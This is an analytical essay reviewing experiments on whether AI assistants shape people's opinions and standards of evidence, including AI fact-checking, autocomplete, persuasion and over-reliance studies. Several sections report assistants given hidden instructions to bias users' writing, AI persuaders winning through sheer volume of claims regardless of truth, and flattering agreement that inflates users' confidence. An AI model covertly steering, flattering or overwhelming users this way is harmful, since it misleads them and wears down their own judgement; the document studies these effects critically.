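Epistemic lock-in also requires people to pass a way of reasoning on to others. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could preserve a machine's strategy this way after the machine was gone.

They paid 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network. Each move cost 50 points or earned up to 400. Someone who avoided losses could make 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. But the 400-point moves lay beyond several losing ones, so a player who accepted three losses could make as much as

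3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

People dislike early losses and rarely find this route. A simple learning program found it after a few minutes of training.

The researchers divided the participants into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine. They watched a replay of that player's moves, copied them, and then tried the same network themselves. Afterwards they solved new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

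Only one of the 15 populations without machines discovered the better strategy. In all 15 that began with machines, people learned it at first, and in nine it lasted through all four later generations. By the end, every player in these populations had learned from another person, in a chain that went back to a machine. Between 30 and 50 percent of players in each generation could also explain in writing that it pays to accept losses, so many understood the principle and weren't just copying moves.

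Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy will last among people if they are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it from each other, and can see that it works better. The last condition seems to be crucial. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines' advantage disappeared when players chose whom to copy at random instead of by score.

Marta has no such score for her lists of pros and cons. This could protect her, because she has no striking success to copy. But she might rely on weaker signs of competence, such as fluency or popularity, which could spread a poor method as easily as a good one. The experiment can't show which would happen, because the researchers designed the networks so that the machine's strategy was better. To learn about lock-in, they could change the rewards after the third generation so that accepting losses was no longer the better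 strategy, and see how long people kept doing it.

Six of the 15 populations lost the strategy, even though its advantage was visible and it could be stated in one sentence. However, each population had only eight players per generation, and larger groups are less likely to forget what they know.

### Does help with fact-checking teach people to check facts?

Fact-checking is more relevant to the lock-in hypothesis because it involves deciding which evidence to trust. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who had checked claims with AI were better at fact-checking without it about ten days later.

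They randomly assigned 640 people to three groups. One explored claims with Althea, a system that could examine a claim's source, find earlier fact-checks, look for evidence on smaller questions, or set out the arguments on both sides. It also invited users to make a provisional judgement as they went. The second group read Althea's verdict with the supporting evidence, and the third read unrelated news. Later the researchers recruited 321 more people, who investigated a claim on their own with whatever websites or tools they normally used. All four groups then judged whether claims were true, false or unproven. At the follow-up they did so without help, and five of the claims were new to everyone. These were the average shares of correct answers:

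| Group | First session | Follow-up, same claims | Follow-up, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored with Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Read Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Searched alone | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |

Both kinds of help made people much more accurate at the time. Ten days later they had forgotten much of what they had learned about particular claims, and they did no better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news. This was true even of those who had worked through the evidence step by step.

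The people who searched alone did much better on the new claims, and Churina and colleagues conclude that unaided practice is the best candidate for producing a lasting skill. This comparison is weaker than the others because people weren't randomly assigned to search alone. Only 46 percent of that group came back for the follow-up, against 67 to 75 percent of the others, and those who returned may have been the most motivated. The researchers report that the advantage holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out. But some of the group may have looked up the new claims, which is hard to prevent in an online survey, and they had been told to search for answers ten days earlier.

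Churina and colleagues also report that the people who explored with Althea kept using its strategies even though their accuracy fell, but their measure doesn't support this. It shows how much a person's use of each strategy changed between the first session and the follow-up, but not whether it rose or fell. For those who explored with Althea, the changes were about as large as the original increases, as one would expect if they had stopped using the strategies altogether.

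A single session is also a weak test of a tool that people use every day. The median session lasted 14 minutes, a tiny fraction of the time that the Indian children spent on the abacus. But other short experiments have had similar results. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI advice helped people while they played a board game with discs, but in later games without it, they finished only 0.25 discs ahead of people who had never had it, well within the margin of error. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to AI did worse than those who had never had it.

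The contrast with the network game may arise because its players had to copy each solution themselves, try again alone, and see how their attempt compared, whereas Althea's users could get the right answer without ever practising the whole procedure. If so, Marta is more likely to absorb her assistant's method by arguing with its lists and redoing them than by just reading the recommendation.

### From strategies to standards of evidence

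None of these studies shows anyone adopting a new standard of evidence. A Go player who learns from a program changes her mind about which moves win, but she still judges moves by whether they win, as she did before the program existed. The players in the network game likewise wanted points throughout. Marta's case is different because her assistant's lists affect what she counts as a good decision. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that users may internalise the reasoning strategies of models, but presents this as a risk, not a finding.

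An experiment could test whether people pick up an assistant's standards of evidence. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use one of two assistants for everyday questions over several months. One would support its advice mainly with statistics and controlled studies, and treat personal accounts as weak evidence. The other would rely on detailed cases and on people with direct experience, and would ask whether a statistic really applied to the user. Both would have to make the same recommendations, because otherwise the groups might end up with different beliefs about the world and search for information differently for that reason. A third group would have no assistant.

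Some weeks after losing access, everyone would take the test suggested for Marta, making a new kind of decision without help, such as which of two roofers to hire. They could pay a small amount to see each piece of information, including complaint rates, a neighbour's story and a surveyor's opinion. The researchers would record what people bought first, how much each item changed their estimate of who would do the better job, and when they stopped buying. If people had picked up the assistants' standards, the first group would buy the complaint rates earlier than the second and give them more weight. If the groups bought the same information but explained their choices differently, they would have picked up only the words.

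A brief search of recent preprints found no completed experiment of this kind, though psychology or education journals may contain one. The closest match, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), is a protocol for measuring how people judge new claims after they lose access to an AI fact-checker. Its comparison groups include one whose AI makes users commit to a judgement before they see its verdict, and one that practises on similar claims without AI. With random assignment, these comparisons would avoid the main weakness of the Althea study. But the protocol measures how accurately people judge claims, and two people can be equally accurate while trusting different evidence. To detect a change in people's standards of evidence, researchers would also have to record what each person looked at and ignored.

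## How AI assistance shifts beliefs and judgements

Researchers know much more about whether AI changes people's opinions than about whether it changes their standards of evidence, because a survey question is enough to measure an opinion. They have studied assistants that suggest words as people write, assistants that argue with people, and systems that respond to judgements people have already made. All of these can change opinions, sometimes by a lot. But a person could change her mind about one issue, such as care homes, and still decide everything else as she did before.

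### Writing with a biased assistant

Suppose Marta is emailing her sister about their father. She types "I think a care home" and her email program suggests, in grey, "would give him the company he needs". Nobody has tried to persuade her of anything, and she can either press a key to accept the words or keep typing.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether an AI assistant's writing suggestions change what people think. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others used an assistant, based on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant praise social media to one group and criticise social media to the other.

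People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Some of this was laziness, because people who finished fastest followed the assistant most. But those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still tended to argue the assistant's side, and on average people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

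In a survey straight afterwards, the writers gave their own opinions. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45 percent said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The assistants moved the opinions in the posts by about half a standard deviation and the opinions in the survey by about a fifth of one. Anyone who judged the writers' views from their posts would have thought the change was more than twice as large as it was.

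Jakesch later joined Sterling Williams-Ceci and others in two experiments, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments can't fully explain the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's position.

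In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those without one didn't change their views. The researchers warned some users beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither made a difference, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

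This is less encouraging than what happened with "delve", which podcasters dropped soon after people began to mock it. But a speaker who wants to avoid a word knows which word to avoid, whereas someone who learns that an assistant may have biased her has to guess how much it changed her view. Most participants didn't believe it had influenced them at all, and about three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion.

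The experiments don't show why writing with an assistant has this effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily when people take the survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes a process with several steps, though its evidence is not strictly causal. In this account, the suggestion first captures the writer's attention. She accepts it readily because she still feels in charge, and then connects it to her own experience. Marta might accept "the company he needs" and add that her father spent most of last winter alone. The assistant chose loneliness as the topic, but Marta now supports the point with her own memory, and she may not remember that she had sat down to write about the cost.

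If this happened often, it could affect which considerations she looks for, and so her epistemic style as well as her opinion. The researchers could easily have checked this by having participants write a second essay without the assistant, but they didn't. They also measured only short-term effects on opinion.

### When only the text changes

An assistant can alter the opinion a person expresses in writing without changing her mind. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use a chatbot however they liked. Twenty-seven of the 55 had the chatbot write a large part of the essay, and their essays took a neutral position 69 percent more often than those of people without a chatbot.

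The trial can't show that the chatbot made people more neutral, because the researchers randomised access to the chatbot but participants decided how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a machine write the essay and also happier with a neutral one. The questionnaires covered satisfaction, creativity and attitudes to AI, but not whether participants themselves thought money leads to happiness. Heavy users said their essays were much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. This suggests some of them knew they were handing in opinions they didn't fully share.

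The heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion than those of people without a chatbot. A change of epistemic style would likewise involve a difference in what counts as evidence, but again this difference is in the text and may not extend to how the writers think.

A second part of the study avoids the problem that people choose for themselves whether to rely on AI. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to three current models. The models changed the meaning of the essays much more than the students had, and tended to change it in the same direction. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks.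 A model instructed to correct the grammar changed this to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which was not the student's opinion.

Such changes can matter even if writers keep their own opinions. The researchers looked at reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, where detection software had classified 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one review by a human and one by a model. The models' reviews were more than twice as likely as the human reviews to cover whether other researchers could reproduce the results, and 84 percent more likely to cover whether the method would work at a larger scale. Human reviewers commented more often on clarity and the relevance of the research.

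A reviewer who submits a model's review may still care most about clarity, but the conference organisers see only what she submits. If enough reviewers do this, scientists will start writing papers to satisfy the models' criteria. The models' way of judging papers would then become dominant without any reviewer having learned it. This is a second way for epistemic lock-in to begin, and it doesn't require users to adopt the assistant's way of thinking.

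### Arguing with an assistant

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader who might be a human or a model, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The models moved people about 13 points more than this neutral chat did. Human persuaders moved them less:

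| Persuader | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive the debaters were. It let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, had already chosen the topics and researched them for about eight paid hours, and they could win up to £1,000.

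The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted almost 90 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

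The number of true claims was a worse predictor than the total number of claims, and how strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. People responded to what looked like evidence and could hardly tell good evidence from bad. They presumably had this weakness before they used the AI, but a system that can produce 37 claims in 15 minutes exploits it more fully than a human can.

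Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, conversations with AI had raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, three times as much as conversations with professional canvassers. Four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either kind of conversation on a new donation.

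So a single conversation has little lasting effect. But people can return to an assistant whenever they like. If each new conversation only restored the original shift, someone who discussed the same subject every week would stay about 13 points away from her old opinion for as long as she continued. Hackenburg and colleagues do not establish whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it.

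In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. These beliefs should be harder to change than political views, since many psychologists think people hold them for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The researchers followed participants for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer and saw most of their effect disappear, so "durably" may need qualification. But changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in political views, because people keep hearing about immigration and tax in the news, whereas someone who stops believing the moon landings were faked may rarely hear the case for it again.

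The same researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, have since tried to find out why the conversations work. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model summarised each belief in a sentence, and participants rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with an AI.

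The researchers removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. They told some people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and told others they were entering a debate. In other versions, the AI tried only to inform, wrote replies half as long, or sent a single message instead of conversing. People's belief in the theory still fell about as much. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments, even though it still told people the theory was false.

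This makes it unlikely that people were simply deferring to a machine they took to be neutral, or responding to its friendliness. The second experiment also included a control group who talked to the AI about topics like cats and dogs, in case people who start with an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time. These experiments support the original finding, but they don't show how long the change lasts, because the main measurement came straight after the conversation.

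### Second opinions and flattery

A system can influence someone just by telling her its answer, without giving any argument. In one experiment in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether each of a series of groups of twelve faces was more happy or more sad overall. They first did this 150 times alone. They began with a slight bias, giving one of the answers 52 percent of the time, but it soon disappeared.

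Participants then judged another 300 groups. For each one, they answered, saw an algorithm's answer and decided whether to change their own. The algorithm was biased, but the researchers told participants only that it had been trained to do the task. When it gave a different answer, people switched to it about a third of the time. When it gave the same answer, they almost never changed. Working with the algorithm also made people more biased than before. Because they always answered before seeing the algorithm's answer, the researchers could detect bias that people had absorbed as well as bias they copied case by case.

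A feedback loop between models and users could make such an error grow further. But the experiment concerns quick judgements about faces, which give people little to reason about. Marta would probably be harder to sway about her father.

People might resist an assistant's influence less when it agrees with them. They tend to like agreement, so training an assistant on their preferences can teach it to flatter. Agreement also makes an assistant's bias harder to notice. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 30 percent of people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions opposed their view, but only 10 percent noticed when the suggestions supported it.

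Flattery distorts judgement because agreement is informative only if it might not have come. Suppose Marta thinks that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, but privately puts the chance at 50 percent. A frank friend would agree with her 90 percent of the time if she was right and 30 percent of the time if she was wrong. If this friend agrees, the chance that Marta was right rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent.

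A flattering assistant might also agree 90 percent of the time if she was right, but 80 percent of the time if she was wrong. Its agreement should raise the chance only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 percent.

If she treats the assistant like the friend, she will be far too confident. She might also stop looking for other opinions, including her sister's. If a flattering assistant taught her to stop after one supportive reply, it would have changed her epistemic style as well as her opinion of her sister.

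### Conclusions or standards?

Almost all of these experiments measured what people concluded, which doesn't reveal how they weighed the evidence. To see why, imagine that Marta's confidence in a claim is a sum:

confidence = starting point + (weight 1 × evidence 1) + (weight 2 × evidence 2) + …

Each piece of evidence has a positive value if it favours the claim and a negative one if it counts against it. Its weight is how much she trusts evidence of that kind, and these weights are part of her epistemic style. Suppose she has a statistic in favour of care homes, worth +2, and a neighbour's bad experience, worth −2. With both weights at 1, the total is 0. An assistant could raise the total to +1 by telling her about another study, worth +1, or by teaching her to give anecdotes half their former weight, so that the neighbour's experience contributes −1 instead of −2.

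A survey about care homes would give the same result whether or not she had changed how she weighs evidence. A change would appear only on a new subject, such as choosing a roofer, where she would give a neighbour's story less weight than before.

Glickman and Sharot come closest to measuring a change in how people reason, because a biased observer judges the same faces differently. But they measured a bias in only one kind of visual judgement, and a person could acquire it without changing their idea of what makes a good reason. The other experiments either gave people new arguments or analysed essays that a model had partly written.

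An assistant that argues from evidence might improve its users' standards, although the discussion so far has assumed that any change would be for the worse. The conspiracy experiments give this idea some support, because they suggest that people who seem immune to evidence will often respond to it if it addresses their own reasons for believing. Few believers have met anyone with the knowledge and patience to do that. Costello and colleagues think that humans might be about as effective as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Someone who had several such conversations might come to expect evidence for claims and start asking for it elsewhere.

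However, people can respond to evidence without having good standards for judging it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them, and their own participants were about as receptive to false claims as to true ones. People who give up a false belief after an assistant presents accurate facts might adopt another if a different assistant presents made-up ones. The Althea trial also counts against the hopeful view, since people who had worked through evidence with an AI were no better at judging new claims ten days later.

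Costello and colleagues already have data that bear on whether arguing with an AI changes people's attitude to evidence. About twelve days after the first of their 2024 experiments, participants completed a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, which included an item on whether what you believe matters more than evidence against it. The researchers used the answers to study who changes their mind most easily. A simple first test would be to compare the answers of people who had argued with the AI about their conspiracy theory with those of people who had discussed something else. People don't always live up to their answers on such questionnaires, so a better test would give both groups a persuasive message on a new subject, containing claims they could check. If their standards had improved, the people who had argued with the AI would check more of the claims than the other group, and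 false ones would persuade them less.

Lock-in could occur even if assistants clearly improved people's reasoning. Suppose assistants taught everyone to trust controlled studies over personal stories. People would probably make better decisions about medicines, where there are many good studies. But the same habit could lead to worse judgements about Marta's father, because no study covers him and the people who know most about him can offer only stories.

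## What happens when people hand their reasoning to AI

When an assistant teaches Marta to distrust anecdotes, she still weighs the evidence herself. She could instead paste her question into the assistant and do what it recommends. She wouldn't adopt the assistant's epistemic style that way, because she would hardly be reasoning at all. But she might lose the practice she needs to tell good advice from bad, which would make it harder for her to notice faults in the assistant's way of reasoning.

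### Offloading and surrender

People have long used things outside their heads to do part of a mental task, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. If Marta adds up a care home's fees on a calculator, she still decides which fees to include, and she would be suspicious if a year's care came to €40. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes this from cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Marta would be surrendering if she asked the assistant whether her father should go into the home and treated its reply as her decision.

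Shaw and Nave build the distinction into a theory of thinking. Many psychologists divide thought into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. On the usual account, people start with an intuitive answer and deliberate only if they sense something is wrong with it. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. Someone who offloads keeps deliberating and uses the AI's output in their own reasoning, while someone who surrenders glances at the question and takes the AI's answer without deliberating.

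AI probably doesn't deserve to be called a third system of thought. People who copy a clever friend's answer also skip deliberation, and we don't count the friend as a system of thought. The experiments had no group with a human adviser, so they can't show that AI differs from other sources of ready-made answers. But the distinction between offloading and surrender is useful even without the theory. Surrender isn't always foolish, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best policy when the AI is more reliable than the person.

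### Following a faulty assistant

To measure surrender, Shaw and Nave adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. This is a question of the same kind:

A lamp and a bulb cost €22 together. The lamp costs €20 more than the bulb. How much does the bulb cost?

The answer that springs to mind is €2. But then the lamp would cost €22 and the two together €24. If the bulb costs b, then

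b + (b + 20) = 22,

so b is €1. Suppose Marta asks an assistant, which replies that the bulb costs €2 because 22 minus 20 is 2. If she enters 2 and moves on, she has surrendered. If she adds up the two prices, gets 24 and corrects the answer, she hasn't.

Participants answered seven such questions. Those with an assistant, a version of ChatGPT, could choose to open a chat window beside each question. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

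In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. Those who had it opened it for just over half of the questions, and when it was wrong they followed it 80 percent of the time. People without it answered 46 percent of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71 percent correctly when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong, including questions where they never opened it.

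The 80 percent figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. The faulty answer was the one people tend to think of first, and those without an assistant got 54 percent of the questions wrong. Many who followed bad advice would therefore have made the same mistake alone. Some may have worked through the question and agreed with the assistant. The fall of about 14 points in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, and it is large for an assistant that people were free to ignore. The assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it.

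A second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy fell, but the pattern stayed the same. Those who consulted the assistant at least twice answered 71 percent of questions correctly when it was right and 12 percent when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had got it right. The others had neither incentives nor feedback. The first three rows show the share of correct answers:

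| | Neither | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Faulty advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with incentives and feedback rejected faulty advice twice as often, and Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces surrender. But these people also scored much higher than the other group when working without the assistant. With a faulty assistant, they scored 19 points lower than they did alone, while the other group scored 12 points lower. The unaided scores come from one question per person, so this difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the assistant's errors did less damage to the group with incentives and feedback. Everyone who got the money also got the feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Marta would get no such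 feedback about the care home.

The three experiments and a small additional online sample included 1,372 people. Those who consulted a faulty assistant adopted its answer 73 percent of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to do so, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely. But an assistant that gets half of such puzzles wrong is much worse than the ones people normally use, and someone who has found ChatGPT reliable at sums has good reason to trust it with another one. The experiments show that people check very little, but not how often this harms them in ordinary use.

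### When the assistant disappears

Epistemic lock-in depends more on what people can do without the assistant than on how they behave with it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which Grace Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. Then the sidebar vanished without warning, and people had to solve three more problems alone. A comparison group solved all fifteen alone. Anyone could skip a problem. These are the average results on the final three problems:

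| Experiment | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The researchers point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a pretest that everyone took alone. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the AI group lost access to AI, in case the sudden change was distracting. The gap in accuracy shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically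 significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were clear.

The scores don't show that anyone lost a skill. The comparison group had just practised on increasingly hard fractions, while many in the AI group had practised very little, so the AI group may only have missed a chance to improve. Skipping is also hard to interpret, because participants got the same pay whether or not they tried. Giving up on a fraction in an online survey is also very different from giving up on a decision about one's father.

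Participants also took the final test within minutes of losing the assistant, at the end of a session of about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might not last for hours or days. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder. If that feeling lasted and spread to other problems, it would be a change in epistemic style, which includes when a person stops inquiring. But it could equally be annoyance that wears off within hours.

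*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, August 2026) reported milder results. In the study, 124 people used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of help from a simulated AI that was always right, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's position and lost the participant a fraction of a point, an amount the researchers varied at random.

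In the final round, all groups were equally accurate. But people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none. They also seemed to have improved less since the first round, though the evidence was weak. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, so the group averages may understate the effect on those who asked.

### Answers and hints

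In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. Most (61 percent) had mainly asked for answers, 27 percent had asked for hints or clarification, and the rest hadn't used it. After the assistant was removed, those who had asked for answers solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the comparison group.

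People chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The people who ignored it solved 89 percent of the final problems, against 77 percent in the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. Ignoring the assistant can't have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the easy pretest had not revealed it. The people who asked for hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers.

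Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the logic puzzles. The share of time on each puzzle that people spent working before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, though this is also only a correlation. How often they asked didn't predict improvement once the researchers had accounted for their initial ability and independent effort.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the October 2026 study of board games, people who had used AI later played about as well alone as people who had never had it. But among those who had used AI, results varied with how they talked to the assistant. The more often people thought aloud in their messages, for example by saying which square they were considering and what the opponent might do next, the better they later played alone (a correlation of 0.36). People who asked what move to make played better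 with the assistant but worse without it (a correlation of −0.22).

People who thought aloud in at least 40 percent of their messages finished 1.8 discs ahead of people who had never had AI. Judging by their first move and self-ratings, they did not seem more skilled at the start. But people who type out their reasoning may be more likely to study the board carefully anyway.

The researchers also reworded real messages and sent them to the assistant again. It was more likely to name a move when the reworded message asked for one directly. So the same product could help Marta reason through a problem but simply give her neighbour an answer, just because they phrase their questions differently.

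A school trial provides stronger evidence because it varied the kind of help. The Hechinger Report's *Does AI actually help students learn?* reports that Turkish high-school students with ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without it, but then did 17 percent worse on a test. According to Liu and colleagues, a version designed as a tutor caused only some of the same harm.

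Using AI can also improve how people later perform without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with access to AI assigned at random. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without AI. A week later they still had this advantage, and the essays they wrote without AI were also better in style and relevance, especially if they had used AI to explain ideas rather than write text. During the first session they had spent less time drafting and more time reading. They had handed over work that taught them little about the topic, unlike the people who asked for fractions, who had handed over what they needed to practise.

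A better-known study of essay writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, refers in its subtitle to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues count it among the studies of lost skill that rely on small samples. A small study of one kind of writing can't support such a general claim. People put less effort into a task while a tool does some of it, which is just offloading. Evidence of a debt would have to appear later, when people wrote without the tool, and in enough of them to rule out ordinary differences between writers.

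### Homework and exams

Laboratory sessions last minutes, but students have now had chatbots for several years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026), a study from the University of California, Irvine and the publisher McGraw Hill, looked for the effects of chatbot use in records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things around on the screen. If students were only getting faster at mathematics, they should have taken less time on both kinds of problem.

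Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell 27 percent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade, where children have less freedom to use AI. On a college placement test, only unsupervised students sped up on word problems.

In supervised tests, students' odds of answering word problems correctly also fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If students had previously got 60 percent right, their odds would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.125, which means about 53 percent right. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a fall of 2 percent to one of 44 percent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 percent, and it is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would make students do worse in supervised tests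 and better in unsupervised ones.

However, Rismanchian and colleagues could not see which students used AI. The study times and the test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether those who rushed their homework were the ones who later failed. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

The researchers may be wrong to call this pattern a sign of cognitive surrender across a whole population. A student who pastes in her homework to get it out of the way may know that she doesn't understand the answer, in which case she hasn't given up her judgement. But she still misses the practice, which may matter more for her later skill than what she believed at the time.

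*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports larger losses in a study of 26,811 Chinese students over 30 months. It compared students who took up AI at different times. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear, so short experiments may miss much of the harm. About 80 percent of the AI users finished their homework very quickly and got high marks, which suggests that they were outsourcing it. The losses were concentrated among these students, while users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little. But students chose whether to use AI, and those who were losing interest in school may have been the quickest to outsource their work.

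### From lost practice to lock-in

People who surrender their reasoning to an assistant are less likely to carry its style of reasoning into decisions they make alone. Surrender could still contribute to lock-in if, through lack of practice, they lost the ability to criticise that style or use another.

The evidence for this second step is indirect. Relying on AI for answers can leave people worse at the task itself, at least for a few minutes in the experiments and perhaps for years among students. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on the intelligence test were better at rejecting faulty advice. Together, these findings suggest that people who stop practising will also stop noticing errors. But the intelligence test measures a fairly stable ability, which may not decline when people stop practising. Shaw and Nave leave open how people learn to detect faulty answers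 over time.

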